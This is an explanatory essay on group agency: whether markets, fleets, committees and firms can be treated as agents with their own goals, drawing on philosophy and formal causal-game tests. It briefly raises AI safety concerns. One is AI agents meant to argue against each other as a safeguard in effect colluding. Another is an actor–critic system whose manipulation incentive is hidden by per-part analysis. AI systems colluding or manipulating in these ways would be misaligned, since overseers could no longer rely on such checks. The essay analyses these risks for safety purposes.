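# Whether a Group of Interacting Agents Can Be Treated as One Agent with Its Own Goals

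## What it means to call a group an agent

A collective is any set of interacting agents considered as a whole, whether or not anyone has organised it. People often explain what a collective does by attributing goals or emotions of its own to it. They say, for example, that a company wants a larger market share or that a state fears its neighbour. Some philosophers think such descriptions are literally true of at least some collectives, and they call this group agency. Computer scientists have also become interested in the subject, because developers are deploying AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) in settings where the agents react to one another.

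Two simplified cases show the difficulty. On a trading floor, one large sale pushes a price down. Other traders have standing instructions to sell if the price falls past a certain level, so they sell too, and the price falls further. The market collapses although no trader wanted a crash. Something similar happened to US share prices in the "flash crash" of May 2010. In the other case, each car in a driverless fleet has a rule to stop when something is in its path and wait until the way is clear. Several cars enter a narrow street from both ends, and the street stays blocked because each car follows its rule and stops for the others.

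How to predict either collective depends on whether it counts as an agent. An analyst who treats the market as just a set of traders will forecast prices from the traders' rules, holdings and reactions. If the market as a whole had an aim, the analyst could leave out much of that detail and forecast prices by working out what would serve the aim.

Whether a group has its own goals also affects where to intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions automatic circuit breakers, which temporarily halt trading when prices move too sharply. A circuit breaker acts on the interaction between traders, so it can work without anyone attributing a goal to the market. A group with its own goal is harder to stop this way because it may pursue that goal by other means, as when a company loses one supplier and looks for another.

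Calling a group an agent also bears on who is responsible for the harm it causes. The law often makes people liable for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues point out that neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent may have intended the harm or had reason to expect it. Even when it is clear who is responsible for each agent, a court may not know how to divide responsibility when several agents are involved. Holding the group responsible might fill this gap. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List takes that possibility seriously for both companies and AI systems, but he treats moral agency as more demanding than agency, so a group could be an agent without being a fit target for blame.

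### Two accounts of agency

List's definition of an agent builds on a 2011 book that he wrote with Philip Pettit. An intentional agent is an entity in some environment that has:

- representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are
- motivational states, which encode its desires or goals about how things should be
- a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

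"Intentional" is a technical term here. It describes states that are about something, such as a belief about the weather, and does not mean "deliberate".

List and Pettit's example of an agent is a simple robot whose one goal is to stand objects upright on a flat surface. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes how the robot's receptors scan a table top for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. The robot must then move, grip and lift in a way that suits the object's size, shape, distance and direction. It may misjudge a bottle's position in odd lighting, or knock a cup near the edge onto the floor, but Pettit requires only that it be reliable in normal circumstances, both in forming its representations and in acting on them.

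Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which turns to follow the sun. The plant reliably produces a result, but the only variation it copes with is the angle of the sun, so Pettit finds it implausible to call it an agent. It lacks what he calls purposive flexibility, the capacity to keep pursuing a goal through significant changes of circumstance by adjusting to them. He relies on intuition to settle how much change is significant. This is not much of a problem for sunflowers, but it matters a good deal for markets and fleets, where people's intuitions differ.

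In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the system will behave as designed. For example, most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do.

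The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense. Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that, on this view, something is an intentional system if it is useful to treat it as one, regardless of what it has inside.

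The intentional stance is convenient for groups, since nobody has to find a belief somewhere inside a company. But it also applies to a great many other things. Dennett uses it for a thermostat that "believes" the room is warm enough and for apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also applies it to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. If lightning qualifies as an agent, it is hard to see why any market would not. List avoids this problem by comparing the intentional stance with the alternatives. The solar system and volcanoes do not qualify, because the physical stance works better for them. For a collective, the alternative is usually a description of its members, and treating the collective as an agent has to work better than that.

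Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, calls Dennett-style accounts instrumentalist and contrasts them with realist accounts, which require real internal representations. He argues that realist explanations of agency should also require some unity of purpose. The two approaches disagree about as-if goals. An as-if goal is a quantity that a collective's behaviour maximises or minimises although nothing in the collective represents it. Suppose a fleet's routes happen to minimise total fuel use while each car's software considers only its own trip. An instrumentalist can count low fuel use as the fleet's goal if this helps with prediction. A realist would first need to find something in the fleet that represents total fuel use.

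Some definitions make agency a matter of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) says that a system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and maintains its performance by adapting when that relation changes. A thermostat does not qualify because its thresholds are fixed and it has no model of outcomes, but a driverless car does because it models how steering and braking change its position and speed. A person has more functional agency than the car because they can imagine what would have happened otherwise and change how they learn. The objective can come from outside the system, so a fleet could still qualify if an operator set its task. The paper also argues that a whole system can have functional agency when its member agents are much simpler, but it does not report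 a measurement of this.

### Patterns, capabilities, goals and agency

A group can show emergent behaviour without being an agent, because emergent behaviour need not serve any purpose. Hammond and colleagues define it as behaviour that a complex entity shows but that none of its interacting parts shows when viewed alone. They exclude effects that simply add up, such as a hundred cars burning roughly a hundred times as much fuel as one. A traffic jam is emergent because it depends on cars reacting to each other.

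An emergent capability is something that a group can do and no member can do alone. The standard example is a termite colony, which builds mounds proficiently even though a single termite may be unable to build one. Hammond and colleagues also imagine three narrow AI systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together, through repeated testing and revision, they could develop dangerous new compounds far beyond the ability of any one of them. But a group can have such a capability without having a goal of its own. The chemistry systems, for example, might do nothing until a person gave them a task.

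An emergent goal is an objective that describes what a group pursues but that no member holds as its own. Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett in ascribing goals only where doing so helps predict behaviour. It may be unreasonable to say that a single termite aims to build a mound, but that aim can be highly predictive of what the colony does. Their hypothetical AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot is instructed only to increase engagement or to filter out unwelcome content, but together the bots steadily shift users' political views.

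The bots as a group may not have a goal. The shift in opinion might be a side effect of what they do, like the heat from an engine. One way to find out is to push opinion back and see whether the bots change their behaviour in ways that restore the shift. They should if the group is pursuing the shift, but they have no reason to if it is a side effect.

A group can have goals and still be bad at achieving them, because goals and capabilities can vary independently. Hammond and colleagues speak of higher-level agency when dangerous capabilities and goals emerge together, and they connect this to the view that intelligence is the ability to solve problems and achieve goals. List and Pettit's conditions are stricter because they also require the group to represent its situation and act on that representation. An observer who ascribes a goal to a group for convenience has not shown that the group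 does this.

### How the whole depends on its members

Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, though simulating them step by step may be the only way to work it out. The blocked street is an example, since someone with the code of every car, the layout of the street and the starting positions could reproduce it on a computer. A property is strongly emergent if it does not follow from the parts even in principle. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent, but this is much disputed. List and Pettit's conditions do not require strong emergence, so a collective can be an agent even if its agency is only weakly emergent.

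The dependence between the levels is called supervenience. A group's attitudes supervene on its members if those attitudes cannot change unless something about the members changes. The group can still judge differently from its members. *Group Agency and Supervenience* argues that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot in general depend only on its members' judgments on that proposition, but must depend on their whole sets of judgments across many propositions.

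Two hospital boards can each split two to one in favour of the claim that a new ward is affordable and still reach different collective judgments on it, because their members disagree in different ways about the costs and income behind it. This is an effect of the "discursive dilemma", in which majority votes on connected propositions can contradict each other. Counting how many members think the ward is affordable would therefore not reveal either board's view. Group agency on this account is still "nothing mysterious", because each board's view comes entirely from what its members contribute.

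Hammond and colleagues also use the term "supervene", writing that a group's objectives supervene on those of its individual members. Read strictly, this is too narrow, because the members' relations to one another matter as well as their aims. For example, two exchanges with identical traders can produce different prices if they use different rules for matching orders.

### Aggregates, joint action and corporate agents

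Human groups come in at least three grades. The lowest is the aggregate, such as the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment. List denies that aggregates are agents because treating them as agents would explain nothing about what they do.

Shared agency is the next grade, and Pettit illustrates it with people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, but nobody can or will do it alone. Each can see that the obvious plan is to form a chain into the water, and that enough others will join in. They do so and save the child. Pettit denies that they are a group agent, because they have no purposes beyond this rescue and no procedure for working out what to do in another situation. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff, an observer could not have predicted the group's response from anything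 about the group as such. List reaches the same conclusion about workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good.

Corporate agency requires what Pettit calls a plan for making plans. A company, church or club has procedures for deciding how to advance its purposes as circumstances change, and these keep working when its personnel change. There is therefore a fact, though a somewhat indeterminate one, about what the group would do in situations that have not arisen. For List, deep disagreement among members about the group's direction does not count against its agency, as long as ascribing agency to the group remains indispensable for explaining its overall behaviour.

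Ant colonies and beehives complicate the scheme. Pettit accepts that they act for discernible goals as a single animal does, and that they persist through changes in nesting sites, food sources and enemies, although their members play their parts more or less mechanically. He assumes that humans could never form a group agent like that, because people regard their contributions as actions they can in principle answer for. A person has to go along knowingly with the part the group requires, though perhaps unwillingly, as when the alternative to a job is starvation.

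A market would be a counterexample to the assumption if it turned out to be an agent, because prices coordinate traders who don't think of themselves as contributing to anything larger. It is also unclear whether software agents are more like the ants or the employees.

List argues that the best theories of firms and states model them as rational actors, and that we cannot explain what these groups do without treating them this way. If an explanation needs a property, we have provisional reason to think the property is real, as with gravity. This is his reply to the objection that even corporate talk is shorthand, and that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means only that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. The argument is weakest in claiming that explanation needs group agency. Economists may find it convenient to treat a firm as one actor, but this does not show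 that a model of the firm's managers would do worse. To show that, we would have to compare the two models for each kind of group.

### Four questions for judging a case

The following questions apply to any collective, human or artificial.

1. Where is the group's boundary? A fleet might be only the cars, or it might include the dispatch software and the operator's staff. Until an observer has drawn the line, nobody can say which changes come from outside and which are the group's own doing.

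2. Does one objective fit the group's behaviour across changed circumstances? With enough ingenuity an observer can find an objective to fit any single episode. The beach rescue fits one perfectly, which is why Pettit turns to the raft and the cliff.

3. Does the group restore that objective when something disturbs it? The disturbance might be the loss of some members, a blocked route or a new rule. Restoration is not sufficient for agency, since a thermostat also brings a room back to temperature, but a group that never compensates for a disturbance gives little reason to speak of a goal.

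4. Does the group-level description predict anything that the members' own aims do not? The fair comparison is with a good account of the members, including what they know and how they react to one another. If that account already yields the same predictions, the group's supposed goal may still be a handy summary, but it adds no predictive power.

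## How a group with a decision procedure comes to hold views of its own

Committees, courts and boards have to turn their members' opinions into one position they can state and act on, and most do it by voting. When the questions before them are connected, voting can leave the group with contradictory views. The group then needs a way to stay consistent, and some philosophers think this is how it comes to have views that are not simply its members' views.

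### Voting on connected questions

Suppose a trading firm has a three-member risk committee that must allow a large position if volatility (the size of price swings) is within limits and the counterparty (the firm on the other side of the trade) is sound. If either condition fails, the committee must refuse. Member A thinks both conditions hold, Member B thinks only the volatility condition holds, and Member C thinks only the counterparty condition holds.

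| | Volatility within limits? | Counterparty sound? | Allow the position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has applied the rule correctly. But if the committee takes a majority vote on every question, it will find that both conditions hold and still refuse the position, contrary to its own rule, because a different pair makes up each majority. A and B accept the volatility, A and C accept the counterparty, and only A accepts both.

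Legal scholars drew attention to the problem in courts. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges hear a breach of contract claim. The defendant is liable if he had a duty not to do something and did it. The judges split in the same pattern as the risk committee, so the defendant wins if they vote directly on liability and loses if they vote separately on the duty and the act.

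The same thing can happen wherever people reason together from several premises. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this general problem the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour.

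A group that decides one question at a time can still contradict itself, because its earlier decisions stay on record. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If members ignore the earlier announcements when they vote, they may commit the party to a budget that does not add up.

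### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting would do better. They considered any rule that takes the members' yes-or-no judgments on a set of propositions and returns a set of judgments for the group. The propositions must include at least two independent ones and their conjunction, as the risk committee's do. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

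- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that members might hold, provided each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap their judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
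- A complete and consistent output: for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, and the group's judgments never contradict each other. The group also accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

The risk committee's votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the committee accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members support it. Exactly two members believe that volatility is within limits, two believe that the counterparty is sound, and two believe that the committee should refuse the position, so the committee must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept their opposites. It would then hold that volatility is too high, that the counterparty is unsound and that the position should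 go ahead, which is also a contradiction.

The theorem does not imply that committees usually contradict themselves. Many sets of votes produce no contradiction, and a committee that considers only one isolated question can safely use majority voting. List explains that majority voting can produce contradictions once the questions include three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed.

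List reports a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees (2006) that strengthens this result. It drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions, and the only rules that satisfy them are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one fixed member's judgments.

### How a group stays consistent

Any real group has to relax at least one of the conditions. The table shows what the risk committee would decide under different rules if its three members kept the same opinions.

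| Rule | Volatility within limits? | Counterparty sound? | Allow the position? | Condition the committee gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Yes | Yes | No | Consistency |
| Majority vote on the two premises only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematicity |
| Majority vote on the position only | No view | No view | No | Completeness and systematicity |
| Unanimous vote on every question | No view | No view | No view | Completeness |
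| Member B decides alone | Yes | No | No | Anonymity |

Unanimity is the strictest form of supermajority voting. List and Pettit report that voting on k propositions always gives consistent results if each proposition needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. The risk committee votes on three propositions, so each would need the support of more than two thirds of its three members, which means all of them. The committee would then have no view on any of the propositions. List and Pettit think most groups working this way would be unable to get anything done.

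A group can also try to bring its members' opinions closer together through discussion, which in effect relaxes universal domain. Members can still disagree, as long as they can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority view on every question is then the middle person's view, so the group's views are consistent because that person's are. No such line exists for A, B and C. If A is in the middle, for example, A supports the position while B and C, on either side, oppose it.

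List and Pettit give more attention to the premise-based procedure, the second rule in the table. The committee votes on volatility and on the counterparty, then applies its rule to the results without voting on the position. This keeps its views consistent and lets it give reasons for its decision. But the committee must then allow a position that two of its three members think it should refuse. In the workplace example, the same procedure commits the employees to a sacrifice that they all oppose.

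The procedure depends on the members agreeing which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that nothing in the propositions themselves determines which should take priority. A committee that was sure it should refuse the position could start from the refusal and conclude that one of the two conditions must fail. Its views would be equally consistent, but it would have a different opinion of either the market or the counterparty.

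This is why List and Pettit deny that a group's attitudes are a simple function of its members' attitudes. As with the hospital boards, an observer needs to know what the members think about the premises and which procedure they use, because counting how many members accept the conclusion would not reveal the committee's view.

Pettit (2003) goes further in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. He argues that any group with a declared purpose will have to enforce consistency at the group level, and that a group that does so is a subject with intentions. Part of his case concerns consistency over time. Suppose the risk committee has recorded that a counterparty is sound, and a month later a trader asks to lend to it. The committee has to either rely on its earlier finding or openly revise it. Its past judgments therefore affect its later decisions much as a person's beliefs do, even if the members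 who made those judgments have left.

### From a committee's judgment to a company's act

A company's decision usually passes through several people and departments. The philosopher Peter French argued that their separate acts become one act of the company through its internal decision structure, which consists of an organisational flow chart and rules for making corporate decisions. In his account, the structure combines individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision and subordinates them to it (summarised in Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*).

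In the trading firm, for example, a trader proposes a position, the risk committee votes on the premises, and a manager signs the order. Someone who didn't know the firm's rules would see only people talking, voting and signing. The rules let us describe the same events as the firm taking a position because it judged the counterparty sound. That description can be correct even if the manager who signs is member B, who thinks the counterparty is unsound.

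A company can have the structure French describes and still hold no views apart from those of its people. If the founder makes every decision, for example, the company may have a flow chart and decision rules, but its reasons will be the founder's. The discursive dilemma shows how a company can act on a set of reasons that no one in it accepts as a whole. French's account explains why the resulting act belongs to the company, a question that also arises when a company faces prosecution.

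### Objections to group minds

Fourie credits Velasquez with the strongest sustained objection to French. Velasquez argues that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely carries out and shapes those members' intentions. In later work he says that only individual people have intrinsic intentionality, because only they have conscious minds in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. On his view, a group has intentionality only in an "as-if" sense, as a useful fiction. People may speak of the group's intentions by analogy with human ones, or someone may declare, as often happens in law, that others are to treat the group as if it had intentions.

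List and Pettit can reply that their conditions for agency concern what a system's states do, and make no mention of consciousness. The risk committee also has something that represents its situation, unlike the fleet that happens to minimise fuel use, because its minutes record the counterparty as sound. Velasquez could answer that minutes represent something only because conscious people read them. This disagreement is about what a belief is, so no result about voting can settle it.

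Other critics accept the voting results but deny that they reveal anything beyond individuals. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, builds on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how humans came to cooperate. People hunting an antelope together have synchronised their intentions, unlike people who run to the same shelter in a storm, each with their own aim. If some of the hunters would rather hunt hares, they need a rule for choosing one animal, and Spiegel uses the theory of judgment aggregation to describe such rules. She treats the result as a fact about how the individuals behave and sees no need to posit a further entity that has the intention.

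Spiegel uses the same formal theory as List and Pettit but interprets its output differently. The theorem cannot settle their disagreement because it concerns which sets of judgments a rule can produce, not whether those judgments belong to a group agent or are just a product of what individuals do.

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, disputes the supposed gap between a group and its members. In his example, three colleagues arriving in Chicago must decide whether to take the train from the airport. Majorities find it safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough, so under the premise-based procedure they take the train, although each colleague individually judges that they should not. But if each colleague also intends to go along with whatever the procedure yields, then each boards the train on their own intention. The gap appeared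 only because the example left out that intention, and the individuals' actions are enough to explain what the group does.

Individuals can also use the procedure for their own ends. If member B is determined to stop the position, B can vote that volatility is too high. C's vote makes a majority, so the committee refuses. An observer who had only the minutes would conclude that the committee was worried about volatility, although two of its three members think volatility is within limits. The refusal is better explained by B's determination to stop the position.

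A defender of group agency can reply that knowing B and C intend to follow the committee is not enough to predict what they will do before it has decided. A trader who wants to predict whether the firm will deal with a particular counterparty may know the committee's past findings but not how its members voted. Treating the committee as having a view is then useful, and perhaps the only practical option. But someone who knew all the votes and the procedure could make the same prediction without attributing a view to the committee. The reply therefore supports describing the group as having views only for people with limited information, which is less than Pettit claims.

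Roth also questions whether an explanatory role, which List relies on, is enough to prove that a group has a mind. A theory that needs group minds would first have to be compelling and better than its rivals. Social science has many individualist theories, so a person who finds group minds implausible can reasonably doubt the theory rather than accept them. Roth compares the group to a puppet that seems to behave intelligently. There is no need to attribute a mind to the puppet, because the puppeteer's mind explains what it does.

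Roth considers whether Pettit may instead be arguing from what a group needs to do. Pettit writes, for example, that a party which tolerated contradictions would become a laughing-stock and could no longer claim to be committed to its purpose. Roth asks whether the party or an individual member faces this practical need. If the party does, the argument assumes that the party is already an agent. If a member does, that member must have a good reason to put the party's consistency above their own judgment. But the better the reason, the easier it is to explain the party's behaviour through its members' own reasoning.

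Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a related puzzle about how group agents begin. Pettit says they form when individuals start to reason at the collective level, but it is hard to see how the individuals could take this step together unless they were already a group agent. The risk committee avoids this difficulty because the firm's managers wrote its procedure before it first met. The firm's founders could have agreed on the firm's first rules just as people agree to form a chain to rescue a child, which does not require a group agent. But if ordinary agreement between individuals is enough to set up the procedure, critics like Spiegel will ask why we need anything more to describe what the group does afterwards.

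### How the group's goals look to its members

*Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* argues that members typically find a group agent's goals relatively inaccessible and hard to revise. The paper describes Kira, the assistant head of a diversity office at a state university. She believes strongly in the aims that led her to take the job, but spends most of her time answering emails, attending meetings and reading reports. After racist graffiti appears on campus and state legislators threaten the office's funding, the university announces a "Day of Diversity" and some minor cuts. Kira feels this response misses the complexity of the problems, and that she has little power to turn ideas into action.

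People who act jointly without forming a group agent are thought to have a different experience. Two people dancing or writing a paper together often feel that they can do more than either could alone, and that the activity is still theirs.

Kira's story combines experiences that friends described to one of the paper's authors, so it illustrates the claim but doesn't show how common such experiences are. The paper also concentrates on groups that work less than ideally. An employee might feel much as Kira does if a remote manager had different priorities, and then the goal would be the manager's. A sense of powerlessness is therefore weak evidence that the group has a goal of its own.

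The premise-based procedure gives one reason why members may find a decision hard to change. Members B and C are a majority and already oppose the position, but their opposition has no effect. To get a different result honestly, someone has to change a member's mind about volatility or the counterparty, or persuade the firm to adopt another procedure. A member who does not know which premises the decision rests on will not know which views to try to change.

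### Which groups qualify

On List and Pettit's account, a group can become an agent through its decision procedure if the procedure produces joint judgments, keeps them reasonably consistent over time, and guides what the group does in pursuit of its goals. The risk committee can meet this standard. Its goal is to keep the firm's risks within limits, and it acts by allowing or refusing positions. If traders routinely ignored its decisions, it would still have opinions on record but could not act on them, and it would be hard to call it an agent. A committee that decided everything by majority vote and left the resulting contradictions in place would also fail to meet the standard, because nobody could predict its actions from its views.

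The firm has a stronger claim than the committee. It controls money and staff, and its decision structure covers many more situations.

A trading floor does not become a group agent in this way. The traders have opinions about volatility and about each other's soundness, but nobody puts a common list of questions to them, and no rule turns their answers into a judgment held by the floor as a whole. If most traders think that a bank is sound and most think that its bonds will default, no trader has to reconcile the two majorities. Prices respond to what the traders do, but the traders have not adopted any price as their joint view and need not defend one. Roth notes that List and Pettit count commercial firms as group agents, but not markets. The company that runs the exchange may well be a group agent, since it has a board and a rulebook, but the board's judgments are the company's, not the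 traders'.

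## Tests for whether a group behaves as one agent

A fleet of cars or a trading floor keeps no record of group decisions, so an observer must infer any goal it may have from its behaviour. Researchers have proposed several formal tests for this. Most apply to single systems, such as a robot or a program, but a few apply to groups.

### Why having a goal can be an empty claim

Formal work on agency usually describes a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent pursues the goal if it acts to maximise the expected value of that number. However, a utility function can assign the same number to every outcome. Every action then does equally well, so any system, even a rock, maximises the function.

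Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, relate this to a known difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour: the same behaviour generally fits more than one goal. They add that a model with a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but only because its predictions are vacuous. A useful test must therefore require more than a goal that fits the behaviour.

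One test is how well a goal predicts the group's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by stating which output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by stating what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead scores a system against a proposed utility function. It models how the system would behave at every level of competence in maximising that function. The score measures how accurately the best of these models predicts what the system does, so a system can count as pursuing a goal even if it pursues it badly.

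Another test is whether a system would choose different actions if its actions had different effects, which is roughly how Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent in *Discovering Agents*. For example, if a plumber swapped the hot and cold pipes, a person would soon learn to turn the other tap. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that none of these tests formally covers a group whose members have different actions, observations and incentives.

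### Replacing many agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. They make this precise with causal games, which are diagrams of variables, some of them decisions, with arrows showing what influences what. In their version, one layer contains events, such as the price a seller sets and the number of sales, and a second contains the mechanisms behind those events, such as the seller's pricing policy and the customers' buying habits. Separating the layers lets an analyst ask how the pricing policy would change if the buying habits did.

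The first step is to define an agent. A policy is a best response to a utility function if no other policy would give higher expected utility, given the mechanisms that determine everything else. A decision-maker is an agent with that utility function if its policy is a best response under every setting of those mechanisms. The framework also allows standards of rationality other than best response.

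The second step is to exclude trivial agents. A non-trivial agent must act differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, even when it has the same information. A thermostat fails this condition because, if an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold.

This condition rules out systems with a fixed policy, but not the constant utility function. A system that changed its policy haphazardly would meet the condition and still maximise a constant. The analyst therefore has to propose a utility function that at least some responses would fail to maximise.

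The third step is to build a simpler causal game in which one agent takes the place of the group. The analyst must supply two translations. One turns detailed events into simple ones, for example by adding up the fuel that each car uses. The other turns interventions on the detailed mechanisms, such as a change to the cars' software, into interventions on the simple ones. The simple game is a valid causal abstraction if, for every intervention that the translation covers, intervening in the detailed game and summarising the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the simple game. The two games must also agree when nobody intervenes. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible intervention in the simple game corresponds to at least one in the detailed game.

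Members can share a goal and still fail this test. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a small game that could describe two delivery vans arranging to meet. Each van gains two points if they meet at the north depot, one point if they meet at the south depot, and nothing if they miss each other. A single agent controlling both vans would always send them north. But if each van expects the other to go south, each does best by going south too, and neither has a reason to change. The one-agent game does not allow for this outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each van correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, because both then go north. Whether the vans form one agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other as well as what they want.

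### A goal that neither part has

The clearest positive example is a type of learning program called an actor–critic system. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose the actions for which the critic predicts the most reward. Neither part is trying to maximise the reward itself, but the program as a whole seems to be.

Suppose the program can choose action 0 or action 1, and either action leads to a good state or a bad one. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.8 and the bad state with probability 0.2. Action 1 leads to the good state 90% of the time, and action 0 only 30% of the time. An accurate critic will rate action 1 at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and action 0 at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so the actor picks action 1. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the ratings to 0.26 for action 1 and 0.62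 for action 0, and the actor switches to action 0. An agent that maximised reward would make the same choices.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all reward and transition probabilities in the one-step version of the problem. A game with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the game with an actor and a critic. Reward is therefore an emergent goal by the earlier definition, although here engineers designed the two parts to produce it.

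When a causal diagram shows the actor and the critic as separate agents, a standard method for reading incentives from it suggests that neither has any incentive to manipulate the state. A safety analyst who relied on that diagram could therefore miss an incentive that the whole program has. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the one-agent diagram as an alternative, and the proof gives a reason to use it.

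The one-agent game leaves out the critic, so it can predict only the effects of changes to actions, states and rewards. If an engineer altered the critic so that it overrated action 0, the worse action, the actor would choose action 0. An analyst would need the two-part game to predict that.

### When fixed rules exclude group agency

The same framework can show that a group is not an agent. Proposition 16 in Jørgensen and colleagues concerns a one-agent game that is a strong abstraction of a many-agent game. It states that the single decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

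- each member has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the other mechanisms change
- the translation never merges different situations that the members can observe into one situation for the group.

Driverless cars can block a narrow street by waiting for one another. If the city altered the street so that waiting never cleared it, every car would still follow its policy of waiting, so the fleet's policy would not change either.

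The condition on merging exists because a coarse description can make a group seem to adapt when it hasn't. Suppose the cars slow down a little in rain and a lot in snow, but the group-level game merges both into "bad weather". In a year with more snow, the fleet would seem to have become more cautious, although every car was following the same rules as before.

The proposition does not cover members that learn, such as a trading program that revises its policy when its profits fall. Whether it applies therefore depends on where the analyst draws the group's boundary. If the fleet includes the engineers who rewrite the cars' rules after a blockage, some of its members adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example and call for a fuller theory of when group agency can and cannot emerge. They suggest such results could help check that AI systems meant to argue against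 each other as a safeguard are not in effect colluding.

### Countries as single agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a one-agent description works when it is only approximate. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, but suffer as the world total rises. The researchers lowered citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute.

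The simplified model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned to translate the changes in citizens' preferences into a change in each country's preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on another 500. They compared the results with a baseline in which the changes have no effect on pollution.

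The tests used three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to do so honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
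|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is mostly a check on the method. When a country maximises its citizens' total utility, that total has the same form as the utility function in the simplified model, so the model is exactly right by construction and the only errors come from the neural network. Median voting is more informative because the model is not guaranteed to be right in that case.

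The low error under median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. The simplified model predicts a country's pollution q from the formula q = α/2 − δQ, where Q is the world total, α reflects the country's appetite for pollution and δ its sensitivity to the total. The researchers estimated δ in advance and left the network to set α. But setting each country's α to 2(q + δQ) makes the formula reproduce any pollution levels exactly. The network's input also includes the changes to all 1,000 citizens. If pollution depends only on those changes, some translation from them to α will fit perfectly whether or not the countries behave like agents, so the triviality problem applies to the translation too.

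The network found a pattern that held for new cases, so pollution under median voting is at least regular enough to learn. A stricter test would give the network data on only a country's own citizens when it sets that country's α. The model would then have to correctly predict the country's reaction to other countries without help from the network.

When a country picks its dictator at random, it does exactly what that citizen wants, so in any one draw it behaves like an agent with that citizen's goal. We can't predict its behavior from one goal, though, because nobody knows in advance who the dictator will be.

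### Information that only the group carries

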